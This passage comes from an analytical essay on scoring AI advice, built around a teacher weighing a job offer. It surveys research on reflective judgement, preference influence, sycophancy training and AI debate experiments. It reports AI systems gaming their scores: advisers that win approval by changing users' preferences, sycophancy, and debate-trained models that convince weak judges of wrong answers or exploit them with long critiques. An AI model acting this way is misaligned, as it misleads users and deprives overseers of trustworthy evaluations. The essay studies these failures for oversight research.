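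The developer could instead ask Ruth six months later, when she knows what her evenings are like. If she took the job because of the warm reply and now works until nine, she will probably rate that reply lower. By then, though, the developer may have replaced the model. Asking later also rewards advice that turned out well by luck, and advice whose harms take longer than six months to appear. And Ruth knows only how the option she chose turned out. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points out that people often come to think better of an option once they have chosen it, so either reply might be rated higher than it deserves.

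*RLHS* (2025) shortens the wait by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. In three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, models trained this way were more useful to the people they advised than models trained on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. However, the ratings are only as reliable as the simulation, and the paper lists long processes with many stages as a weakness, a category that includes careers.

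A third score comes after prompted reflection. Ruth goes through her ten-day procedure and then rates the two replies. Her anger has had time to fade and she has read the contract, so the plainer reply should do better. A single rating could take 20 hours of her time. This score also rewards replies that suit the procedure. If nothing in the ten days makes her think about her pension, the adviser's score won't suffer for ignoring it. And if she reads the replies before she reflects, they can influence the reflection she uses to judge them.

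The fourth score is a prediction of what she would say after long deliberation. Suppose a developer needs 10,000 ratings. Immediate ratings at 30 seconds each would take people about 83 hours, while reflective ratings at 20 hours each would take 200,000 hours. If people reflected on 1 per cent of the cases, as in Christiano's sketch of how a machine could learn a considered judgement, that would take 2,000 hours, and a predictor trained on their answers could score the rest. But training the adviser on these predictions would reward any advice the predictor overrates. If most teachers in the sample decided to stay, an adviser could score well by telling every teacher to stay.

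### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to build such a predictor. It examined whether quick answers, which are easier to collect, could make up for a shortage of slow ones. In one task, volunteers judged comparisons such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, could change it during the next minute, and then had three more minutes before their final answer. In the other task, they judged whether statements by American politicians were true, using a search engine and taking up to eight minutes in total. More than 800 people gave over 25,000 judgements.

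The researchers then trained several algorithms to predict people's final answers. In the hardest version, only 3 per cent of the training examples included the final answer, and most of the others included only the quick one. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better.

| Method | Politics, all final answers visible | Politics, 3 per cent visible | Estimation, all visible | Estimation, 3 per cent visible |
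|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50 per cent | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Collaborative filtering, as used to recommend films | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Knowing the true answer and how people usually respond to such truths | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

Collecting fewer slow answers would save money, and hiding nearly all of them made the predictions only a little worse, but the predictions had little accuracy to lose. With most slow answers hidden, the best methods beat a constant guess of 50 per cent by only 7 per cent on politics and 19 per cent on estimation. The regression, which did best when all the answers were visible, ignored both the content of the question and the identity of the person answering. It predicted from how people in general answered each question, so it captured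 nothing about how any individual thinks.

Evans and colleagues say that their dataset was a poor test. People's slow answers were too similar to their quick ones. Differences between people were hard to tell apart from noise, and the most accurate two-thirds may not have differed in skill at all. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for an algorithm to learn which kinds are hard. The tasks also had correct answers, whereas Ruth's question may not. The team started a third task, in which researchers judged how useful a paper was for their own work, but too few people took part.

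Ought, the research organisation that ran the study with Oxford, lists the data-collection app as discontinued on its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*. The page connects the work to distillation, in which a fast system learns to reproduce judgements that took people much longer. The longer-term aim, described in Evans's slides *Predicting Slow Judgment*, is an agent that takes whichever action people would approve of most after slow judgement. Language models have since become far better at understanding questions, so the weakest part of the 2018 system would be easy to improve. But knowing more about whales doesn't help a model predict how Ruth would weigh her pupils against her salary. It would still need judgements from people who had spent days on such questions.

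### When the adviser changes the judge

All four scores have another problem if the adviser can change the person who gives them. That person's approval is no evidence of good advice if a harmful adviser could win it just as often as a helpful one, in the same way that being persuaded by a technique is no evidence for a conclusion if the technique works equally well for the opposite conclusion.

Training makes this worse, because it searches for whatever earns approval. Let π stand for everything the adviser does and π₀ for doing nothing. Let V₀ be the person's present way of rating events and V_π the way they will rate them after the adviser has had its effect. If the person would not have changed without the adviser, the gain from using it, measured by final approval, is

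V_π(π) − V₀(π₀) = [V₀(π) − V₀(π₀)] + [V_π(π) − V₀(π)].

The first bracket is the improvement by the person's present standards, and the second is the extra approval that comes from changing those standards. An adviser trained on the total can increase it by raising either one.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI's positive score comes entirely from the second bracket. The AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who initially rates each showing at −100 and doing nothing at zero. After the first showing he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates every showing at +100, including the first in retrospect. Over three showings the first bracket is −300 and the second is +600, so the AI scores +300 for something Bob would have hated.

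If Bob rated each showing as it happened, the total would be −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. Influence would then be rewarded only from the third showing onwards. Under final approval, it is rewarded even with a single showing, because Bob gives his rating after he has changed. Carroll and colleagues describe final approval as "carte blanche" for influence and think standard RLHF is close to final approval, since people usually compare replies after reading them.

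A good teacher gains from the second bracket too, so a rule that the adviser should never gain from it would be too strict. Callard's music student, who finds the first concert dull but then gets a lifetime of pleasure from music, could have the same numbers as Bob. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling Bob's story so that the influence seems welcome, without changing the mathematics. So we can't tell from the numbers alone which changes are legitimate.

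They compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue when people's preferences change:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Any influence that wins final approval is acceptable |
| Initial | The person's at the start | It can lock in views they would have outgrown |
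| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if their preferences develop as they would have without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic | The person's, one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the AI can't plan |
| Privileged | Those of one version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
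| ParetoUD | Every version's: none may do worse than without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Some of these correspond to standards used earlier. Natural shifts relies on people who never encountered the influence, like group C in the four-group comparison, although it doesn't require them to reflect. A prediction of what Ruth would say after long deliberation is a privileged objective. ParetoUD works like the strict rule that an influence helped only if every reasonable procedure gives that result, and it leaves just as many cases undecided. For example, the original Bob objects to the showings but the converted Bob wants them, so the AI may do nothing.

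Using people's initial ratings seems the safest way to stop an AI from gaining by changing them, but the AI can still push people away from those ratings. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI helps him become one, but he hates the life and rates every further day of it at −10. The AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

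Carroll and colleagues also examine whether it helps to wait longer before scoring. Waiting exposes clickbait, which people enjoy at first and resent later, and they report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But waiting also gives an AI time to make up for any low ratings it receives while changing someone. They prove this for a simple case in which a person can change only once and can't change back. If the person's average rating after the change is higher than the best the AI could achieve without it, then over a long enough period the AI will always do better by changing them. A six-month delay may therefore penalise the adviser that misled Ruth about her hours but reward one that taught her not to mind them.

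### Limits on how far an adviser may change someone

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change what people want, and they try to set limits on it. Their adviser tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, and it must keep within five constraints. One is reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, including the changes in the person, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end. D is how dissatisfied they are when they look back with those preferences, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction allowed. This constraint tests the whole course of change against the preferences it produced, so a converted Bob would pass it easily. Kanwal and Tran rely on four other constraints to catch what it misses.

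Suppose Ruth gives her pupils' needs a weight of 60 out of 100, and without an adviser the weight would stay there for the next eight weeks. One adviser shows her a letter from a former pupil in the first week, which permanently raises the weight to 80. A second soothes her conscience a little every week, and the weight falls by 5 each time until it reaches 20. A third leaves her alone for six weeks, then soothes her conscience much more strongly in the last two, and the weight falls to 40 and then to 20. Neither soothing adviser tells her anything false, and with either one she takes the job and is glad she stopped worrying.

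Both soothing advisers pass the endorsement test. They also do well on inner coherence, which limits conflict between a person's wants, goals and deeper values, because Ruth is no longer torn between the salary and her pupils. Under the epistemic integrity constraint, an AI must not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind someone's preferences, and these advisers have introduced none. Under the empowerment constraint, an AI must keep a person's options open when it is unsure what they want. This might delay Ruth's resignation, but the constraint weakens as the AI becomes more certain of what she wants.

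This leaves bounded influence. At each step, Kanwal and Tran measure how far the person's preferences are from where they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The sum of these distances has to stay within a budget.

| Adviser | Distance from the baseline, weeks 1 to 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The letter | 20 every week | 160 |
| Steady soothing | 5, 10, 15, and so on up to 40 | 180 |
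| Late soothing | 0 for six weeks, then 20 and 40 | 60 |

A budget of 100 would rule out the letter but allow the late soothing, which is probably the wrong way round. The total counts every week that a difference lasts, so it penalises early influence most, even when Ruth would welcome it.

Kanwal and Tran also set a limit for each step, which they describe as the largest shift allowed at one time. On that reading, a limit of 10 points a week would stop the letter but not the steady soothing. Their formula, however, limits the distance from the baseline, not the size of the latest shift. A limit of 25 on that distance would allow the letter and eventually stop both soothing advisers, but only because they move Ruth further. An adviser that soothed her by 20 points and then stopped would pass. The formula also compares average preferences, so an adviser equally likely to raise or lower the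 weight by 20 could appear to have no influence.

Some of these faults would be easy to repair, but choosing a baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational AI with a human tutor instead of with no teaching, and they admit that leaving people alone is a bad standard when their existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They leave the distances, tolerances and baseline open, and present the five constraints as one possible set. The Alignment Research Center's proposal would help because versions of the person whom the adviser never influenced would also judge the result, so the soothing advisers would have to satisfy a version of Ruth who still cared about her pupils.

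### Asking which value is wiser

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that preferences are the wrong target. Ruth's preference for staying over leaving doesn't include her reason. She might stay out of loyalty or fear, and an adviser given only her preference would treat the two alike. Some values may also be impossible to measure on one scale, so no single number would represent what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors think an AI should instead meet standards that fit its role and that the people it affects could agree on.

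People already judge professional advisers partly by whether they fulfil their duties. A solicitor who hides a conflict of interest has done wrong even if the client is pleased. An AI adviser could likewise have a duty to mention the clause about evening messages, however Ruth changes and whatever she later thinks of it. But people have to agree on the duties first, and they will disagree most about the questions that reflection also leaves unclear.

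Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to collect values directly in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They asked people how a chatbot should respond to difficult requests, such as one for advice about an abortion. A language model interviewed each person to find out what they would pay attention to in order to make such a choice well, and summarised this as a value. People then read about someone who had moved from one value to another in that situation, and said whether that person had become wiser. Each yes adds an arrow from the first value to the second, and the values with the most arrows pointing to them rank highest.

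For Ruth's request, one person might want the adviser to help her keep her promises to her pupils, and another might want it to help her leave in a way that lets them manage without her. If most people thought that someone who moved from the first value to the second had become wiser, the adviser would help her plan a good handover.

Klingefjord and co-authors tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive requests. About 89 per cent felt the process represented them well, and about the same share thought the result was fair even if their value did not rank first. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often rose in the ranking, although nobody had marked those people as experts.

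This comes closer to a reflective judgement than a rating does, because people compare two ways of looking at a choice and say which one improves on the other. But a language model helped word the values and the stories, so it may have influenced the answers. The figures for fairness and representation also measure only immediate approval. The researchers could test whether people would keep their judgements by repeating the comparisons some weeks later, with the best case against each value.

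### Written instructions for advisers

Developers also write documents that describe how they want a model to behave, and use them in training. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (17 April 2026) is a draft passage for such a document. Its author imagined people asking for advice on important decisions, wrote the answers an AI should give, and compared them with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The author spent only a couple of days on the draft and calls its conclusions very tentative.

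Under the draft, the AI should help people see options they have missed. Ruth has asked whether to take the job or stay, so the AI could suggest a later start or a part-time contract. When the stakes are unusually high, it should ask whether the person is deciding too quickly, alone or with too little information. It may raise something Ruth didn't ask about, such as her exam class, but it should say that this is a separate point. If it disagrees with her, it should say so, give the reason and move on.

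The author found that the three chatbots tended to go straight into a detailed analysis of any question. One imagined user is the chief executive of an AI company whose safety team wants to pause development. The chatbots mostly offered strategic advice and rarely questioned how the user was making the decision. The draft's own answer suggests a 90-day pause with conditions for resuming, and points out that anyone in that position would be inclined to overrate their company's safety culture.

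In another of the draft's cases, an AI recommends that an executive at OpenAI give the alignment team more computing power. It discloses that this is partly because of the benefits to society, so a reader who dislikes the recommendation can at least see the reasoning behind it. The executive thinks the team's worries are science fiction, and wants help to justify giving it very little. The AI replies that many experts take these risks seriously, including some of the company's leaders, and then helps to explain the low allocation honestly.

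To decide whether to question how someone has framed a choice, the AI should ask, "would the user thank you for this reframe, either now or in hindsight?" This is a sensible rule for a friend, but the word "either" makes it weak as a training target, because an adviser could satisfy it by flattering Ruth now or by changing her so that she is thankful later. Requiring thanks both now and in hindsight would be too strict, since some useful challenges are unwelcome at first. The draft also tells the AI to hold back if it expects the person to find a challenge frustrating, which could again favour immediate approval. But it gives the AI more reason to speak up when the stakes are higher and the person's view of the choice is narrower.

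OpenAI and Anthropic address some of the same issues in their own documents. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, forbids the model to steer users toward its own agenda through manipulation or through selective emphasis and omission, and tells it not to be sycophantic. It is more cautious than Forethought about the model's own views on what is good for society, although raising a consideration openly would probably satisfy both. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models allows influence only through legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. It treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which is close to the test of telling people how an influence works.

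Anthropic's document also treats reliance on Claude as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. This gives the model an aim but not a procedure, because it leaves open how long the person would reflect and what they would hear while doing so. That hardly matters for code, but it might matter a great deal if Ruth began to bring every disagreement at work to Claude.

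### Training against sycophancy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to train models to stop siding with the user in personal conflicts, where there is no correct answer to check against. They suspected that models are sycophantic partly because training makes them focus on the user and overlook everyone else. Their method, PlurPO, has the model identify who else a situation affects. If Ruth complained about the promotion, they might be her pupils, the head teacher and the colleague who got the post.

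The model writes ten possible replies, some of them from these other people's points of view. A frozen copy of the model then plays Ruth and each of the three other people, and marks whether that person could accept each reply's stance toward Ruth. Training favours replies that everyone accepts over replies that at least one person vetoes. The training uses no human ratings. The method uses a veto instead of a vote so that a majority cannot override one person's serious objection.

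They trained four fairly small models and tested them on requests they had held back from training. These are their main results:

| Test | What the figure measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | Gap between the model and human advisers in how often they endorse the user's action | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Statements of intent to cause harm | Endorsing the action | 34.4% | 3.4% |
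| Conflicts in which Reddit users blamed the person asking | Finding that person not at fault | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| The same conflict told by each side in turn | Finding both people not at fault | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The last test is a version of arguing for the opposite conclusion. If a model clears whoever tells the story, Ruth learns nothing when it clears her. After training, this happened less than half as often as before, but still in about a quarter of cases.

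Training a model to stay neutral did not work as well. When people said they intended to do something harmful, the neutral model took an explicit position in fewer than 1 per cent of its replies, compared with about 86 per cent for the PlurPO model. The neutral model also tended to comfort people. When someone admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, it replied that their feelings were valid and didn't mention the cheating. In an earlier study, warning users that a model was sycophantic changed how they saw it, but didn't reliably reduce its effect on whether they thought they were in the right.

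The improvement depends on what counts as a good answer. One test used posts in which Reddit users had blamed the person asking, and its standard was the verdict of the top-rated reply, a quick judgement by strangers who heard one side. In another, each side described the same conflict in turn, and the model passed if it gave the two tellers opposite verdicts, even if it blamed the wrong person. For general advice, the researchers had tuned the method on similar requests to match how often human advisers endorse people, so some of that improvement was to be expected. They measured only the models' answers and did not ask users what they thought of their conflicts afterwards.

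The training also made the PlurPO model more likely to blame people whom the crowd had cleared in the Reddit conflicts, although the model did not show this bias when given both sides' versions. If Ruth is right about the head teacher, a model with this bias could talk her out of a fair complaint.

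## When the arguer is trying to win

Ruth's recruiter could write a hundred truthful messages about the job and send only the one most likely to make her resign. An AI can choose from far more messages, and training on approval pushes any adviser toward choosing what persuades. Ruth can learn little about her reflective judgement from an argument chosen because it persuades, unless something makes sound arguments more persuasive than unsound ones. Debate is meant to do this by giving the arguer an opponent. Ruth could also have her own assistant that reads messages before she does and can recognise how they persuade.

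### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way of training AI in 2018. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a version in which two AI systems answer a question and then argue about their answers. A person reads the transcript and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, though the judge may declare a tie. Neither system needs to aim for truth. Irving and Askell hypothesize that if both play as well as possible, each making whatever argument most convinces the judge, the winning answers will be true and useful. A system that lies should lose, because its opponent can expose the lie.

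In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The Alaska debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The Alaska debater can't think of an answer, so Bali wins. The Alaska debater could instead have objected that Bali is too hot, and the Bali debater could have replied that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold. If the Alaska debater had then said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, the Bali debater could have pointed out that it is January.

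The judge reads only one of these exchanges. But if the Alaska debater is good at predicting which arguments will win, and the passport argument was the best it could find, its other arguments would probably have failed too. A short debate can therefore replace a very long one, but not if the debaters are poor at predicting what will win, because they will then leave out arguments that matter.

A judge can also follow an argument she could never have thought of herself. If she is willing to drop a bias once someone points it out, debate should improve her judgement. If she welcomes anything that confirms the bias, the debater who appeals to it will win, and training will produce debaters who do this skilfully. Irving and Askell's intuition is that debate may therefore have a threshold of ability, improving the judgements of people above it and worsening those of people below it. The threshold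 might vary between questions, and they don't claim to know which side of it most people are on. Ruth could be above it when she judges a claim about her working hours, which she can check in the contract, and below it when she judges the head teacher while she is still angry with him.

### What a fair test requires

When Irving and Askell wrote in 2019, AI systems couldn't yet debate in ordinary language, so they proposed experiments in which people played all the parts. The experiment should ask whether the winning strategy is honest. Picking debaters at random can't answer that, because people with more practice might learn to lie successfully. They also listed what a suitable question would need:

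| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| The experimenters know the true answer | Otherwise they can't tell whether the right side won |
| The false answer is plausible | An obvious truth would win with any judge |
| The debaters know more than the judge | Otherwise one could simply ask the judge |
| A complete proof is too long for the debate | Otherwise a debater could ignore the opponent |
| The judge can check some facts | Nobody can usefully debate a coin toss that only the debaters saw |
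| Nothing gives the liar away | A nervous voice or a long pause would not betray an AI |
| There are enough questions, judges and debaters | Otherwise chance could explain the result |
| The question involves a known bias (optional) | This would show whether debate reduces the bias or strengthens it |
| The task is realistic (if possible) | Results from puzzles may not carry over |

In one of their informal debates, two experts argued about whether P and BPP, two classes of computing problem, are probably the same. (Roughly, a computer can solve P problems efficiently, and BPP problems efficiently if it may make random choices and occasionally be wrong.) One expert was lying. A layperson watched, said very little, and afterwards believed the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, but the honest expert had no way of knowing this and never corrected it.

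In the next debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, a lay judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and the people who later read the transcript all identified the honest expert. Irving and Askell offer this as an illustration, not data. But the first debate shows that an honest arguer can lose just by not knowing what the judge is thinking, even when the opponent uses no clever trick.

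The first requirement in the table is a problem for studying reflective judgements, because nobody knows the true answer to how much Ruth's loyalty to her pupils should weigh against her salary. Nearly all the later experiments have therefore used factual questions.

### Debate against a single adviser

Experimenters usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser defends the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge, though a good chatbot should be wrong less often.

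Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked people questions about science-fiction stories that they couldn't read. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, had the whole story and could show the judge short verified quotations. At the end, the judge's score was

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Each debater scored log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer, so a liar did better by being believed. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing a single adviser.

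In debates, 46 per cent of the mistakes happened when the honest side missed an important argument or piece of evidence. With a single adviser, 52 per cent happened because the adviser obscured the evidence. Better arguers should miss less when they argue the honest side of a debate, but they should also mislead more often as single advisers. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, however, debate did no better than a single adviser.

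In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stronger AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time without help, 78 per cent with a single adviser and 88 per cent with a debate. To imitate the recruiter with his hundred messages, the researchers also had a model write up to 16 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model, without access to the story, rated most persuasive. With an AI as judge, this selection made single advisers more misleading but debates more accurate. The honest side gained more from the extra persuasiveness than the dishonest side.

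This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but the task suited the honest side. The story usually contained a passage that supported the true answer, and the judge knew that the quotations were real. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also used AI judges and tried a wider range of tasks. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them when the adviser's side was chosen at random. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge to quote from, debate didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. Debate may therefore help mainly by bringing out facts that the judge lacks. Ruth could use that kind of help to learn about the company's hours, but she can't learn from a quotation what her evenings are worth.

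### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people have firm opinions, unlike a story they haven't read. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Participants judged specific claims as true or false before and after hearing from GPT-4o, either in a debate or as a single adviser. The correct answers came from scientific articles. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a single adviser.

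The published percentages also allow us to count how often people changed their minds in each direction:

| | Sessions | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 74 | 43 |
| Single adviser | 448 | 79 | 85 |

Debate helped by creating about half as many new errors as a single adviser did. It didn't correct more of the existing ones. When single advisers disagreed with the judge, they changed the judge's mind 75 per cent of the time if they were right and 51 per cent of the time if they were wrong. But judges' first answers were more often right than wrong, so wrong advisers had more judges to persuade, and slightly more than half of the changes that single advisers caused were for the worse.

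Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both sceptics and people with mainstream views. A single adviser raised sceptics' accuracy from 59 to 64 per cent but lowered the other group's from 63 to 56 per cent. Sceptics still did better with debate than with a single adviser, although chance could explain the difference.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger experiment with 507 people. Each person judged only one question about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, and about half started with a false general belief about the topic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from human judges in these experiments.

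| Experiment | Subject | Before or without help | After a single adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Hidden stories | Could only guess | 74 | 84 |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden stories | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 | 61 (adviser), 63 (debate) | 60 | 70 |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known technology | 51 (adviser), 41 (debate) | 49 | 58 |

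Debate comes out nine or ten points ahead every time, but the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The people in the debate group began with 41 per cent correct, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anything that made them doubt their first answers would have brought them closer to 50 per cent, even if they had learned nothing. Comparing the final scores of 58 and 49 per cent is safer, but there seem to have been fewer than a hundred people in each group, so chance could produce a gap of that size. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements without having experts check them.

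To test whether people had learned something more general, the researchers had another group read a debate on one question and answer a different question about the same topic. Accuracy rose from 51 to 58 per cent, which could again be chance. If the effect is real, people had changed their view of the topic instead of just remembering who won.

### Strong judges and weak ones

Experiments with AI judges give some evidence on whether Irving and Askell's threshold exists. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to judge from the standpoint of someone with either true or false general beliefs. After debates, its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent with true beliefs and fell from 13 to 8 per cent with false ones. These changes are small, but they fit the pattern Irving and Askell feared, in which debate reinforces the judge's existing beliefs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false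 beliefs rose from 4 to 20 per cent. Carro and colleagues told the judges both to keep to their standpoint and to revise it for good reasons, so the models may have differed in which instruction they followed.

Among models with no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. This fits a threshold that judges must pass to improve, but the threshold can't simply be how well a judge answers alone, because the human judges started out less accurate than Gemma and still improved.

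*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. In its experiments with code and logic puzzles, one AI proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. In three of the five pairings of critic and judge, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In these pairings the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the two groups differ in the same way as being convinced by reasons differs from deferring to an adviser.

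The critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. If the same is true for people, Ruth might gain more from one well-informed critic whose claims she checks than from a long exchange she only reads.

None of these debaters had been trained to win using the judge's verdicts, and such training should create the strongest incentive to mislead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model this way on mathematics. The model proposed a solution, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether it was right. The first model's reward was r, the share of votes that accepted the solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received 1 − r.

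Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising after its answers had begun to get worse, because it was learning to convince the judge of wrong answers. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. In early runs, though, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing very long critiques, which the judge favoured. A limit of at most 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think training debaters will probably teach them to exploit the judge unless the rules stop them. Whether honesty wins therefore depends on the rules as well as the judge, and people have to find a weakness in the judge before they can write a rule against exploiting it.

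On questions with no agreed answer, researchers have studied what debaters do more than whether judges reach better judgements. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models read a description of a judge who disagreed with them, then chose which side of a subjective question to defend. They tended to choose the judge's side. They were more persuasive when they defended their own earlier view, although their arguments against that view got higher quality ratings in direct comparisons. If Ruth's debaters could choose their sides, both might argue for whatever she seemed to want, so someone has to assign one of them the other side.

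### An assistant that reads the message first

A debate requires both arguers to accept its rules, and the recruiter has no reason to accept them. Christiano once described a future in which automated systems look at most messages before he does and tell him what effect each is meant to have. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, asked how this would work against a patient attacker. Dai might, for example, tell his own AI to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopted a certain ideology and began spreading it to his friends. Christiano's assistant would need some way to tell these conversations from an ordinary friendship.

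Christiano answered with a model in which X is the judgement a person would reach after idealised deliberation, and X′ is the judgement they actually reach after reading whatever messages they happen to see. The assistant cares about X but can observe only X′, so it acts on X″, its best estimate of X. An attacker sends a message M to distort X′, hoping to distort X″ as well.

To see when this fails, let K be everything the attacker knows when choosing the message, and suppose the assistant knows all of it too. The assistant also sees the message and its effect, so its estimate is

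X″ = E(X | K, M, X′).

The attacker wants to know what this estimate will be on average if he sends M. By the rule that a person's expected later belief should equal their present belief,

E(X″ | K, M) = E(X | K, M).

The message plays no part in the idealised deliberation, so it can't change X. The attacker also chose it using only K, so his choice reveals nothing more about X. Therefore

E(X | K, M) = E(X | K).

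The message doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the attacker should expect the same estimate on average whatever he sends. This means he can't push the estimate in a direction he chose beforehand.

Suppose the recruiter and her assistant both think there is a 50 per cent chance that Ruth would decide to leave after idealised deliberation. Left alone, Ruth has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the judgement she would reach after idealised deliberation. The recruiter's message makes her much more likely to say she will leave, especially if she would have decided to stay after idealised deliberation.

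| | No message | Recruiter's message |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth says "leave" if X is "leave" | 80% | 90% |
| Ruth says "leave" if X is "stay" | 20% | 60% |
| Overall chance that she says "leave" | 50% | 75% |
| Assistant's estimate that X is "leave", if she says "leave" | 80% | 60% |
| Assistant's estimate that X is "leave", if she says "stay" | 20% | 20% |
| Average of the assistant's estimates | 50% | 50% |

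With the message, the assistant's average estimate is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 per cent. The recruiter has moved Ruth by 25 points without changing that average, because the assistant gives less weight to her saying "leave". An assistant that didn't know how the message works would still read "leave" as 80 per cent, and its average estimate would rise to 65 per cent.

The recruiter can still do harm. Without the message, the assistant would guess X correctly 80 per cent of the time. After it, the assistant is right only 65 per cent of the time, because Ruth's answer is now weaker evidence of what she would conclude on reflection. Christiano likewise concluded that if a message predictably shifts X′, the assistant knows that X′ has become less informative. The assistant would do better to act before Ruth reads the message, by filtering it out or adding a warning. If the message invites a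 false conclusion, the assistant can explain the mistake. If it contains a threat, the assistant can help her follow whatever policy she has chosen for threats.

All this assumes that the assistant knows as much as the attacker. Christiano thinks this is a reasonable goal, because recognising a manipulative message should take about as much skill as writing one. If an attacker generates many messages and picks the one he expects to work best, an equally capable assistant will also expect it to work. But equal skill may not be enough, because a recruiter who has studied thousands of teachers knows things about Ruth's likely reactions that her assistant may not. A rich company may also have a better model. Christiano adds that nobody has defined the idealised deliberation, and that deferring to someone involves more than treating their judgement as evidence. He also notes that other people's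 judgements are evidence about X too, and the attacker may know more about those people than the assistant does.

### Errors that nobody can detect

Dai describes a subtler attack, in which an attacker imitates a normal conversation about philosophy, or about what one ought to do, using an AI to choose each remark so that it leads toward a particular conclusion. The argument may contain a philosophical error that neither the person nor the assistant can find. Dai thinks they could reliably find such errors only if someone had first worked out which kinds of reasoning lead to true philosophical conclusions, and nobody has.

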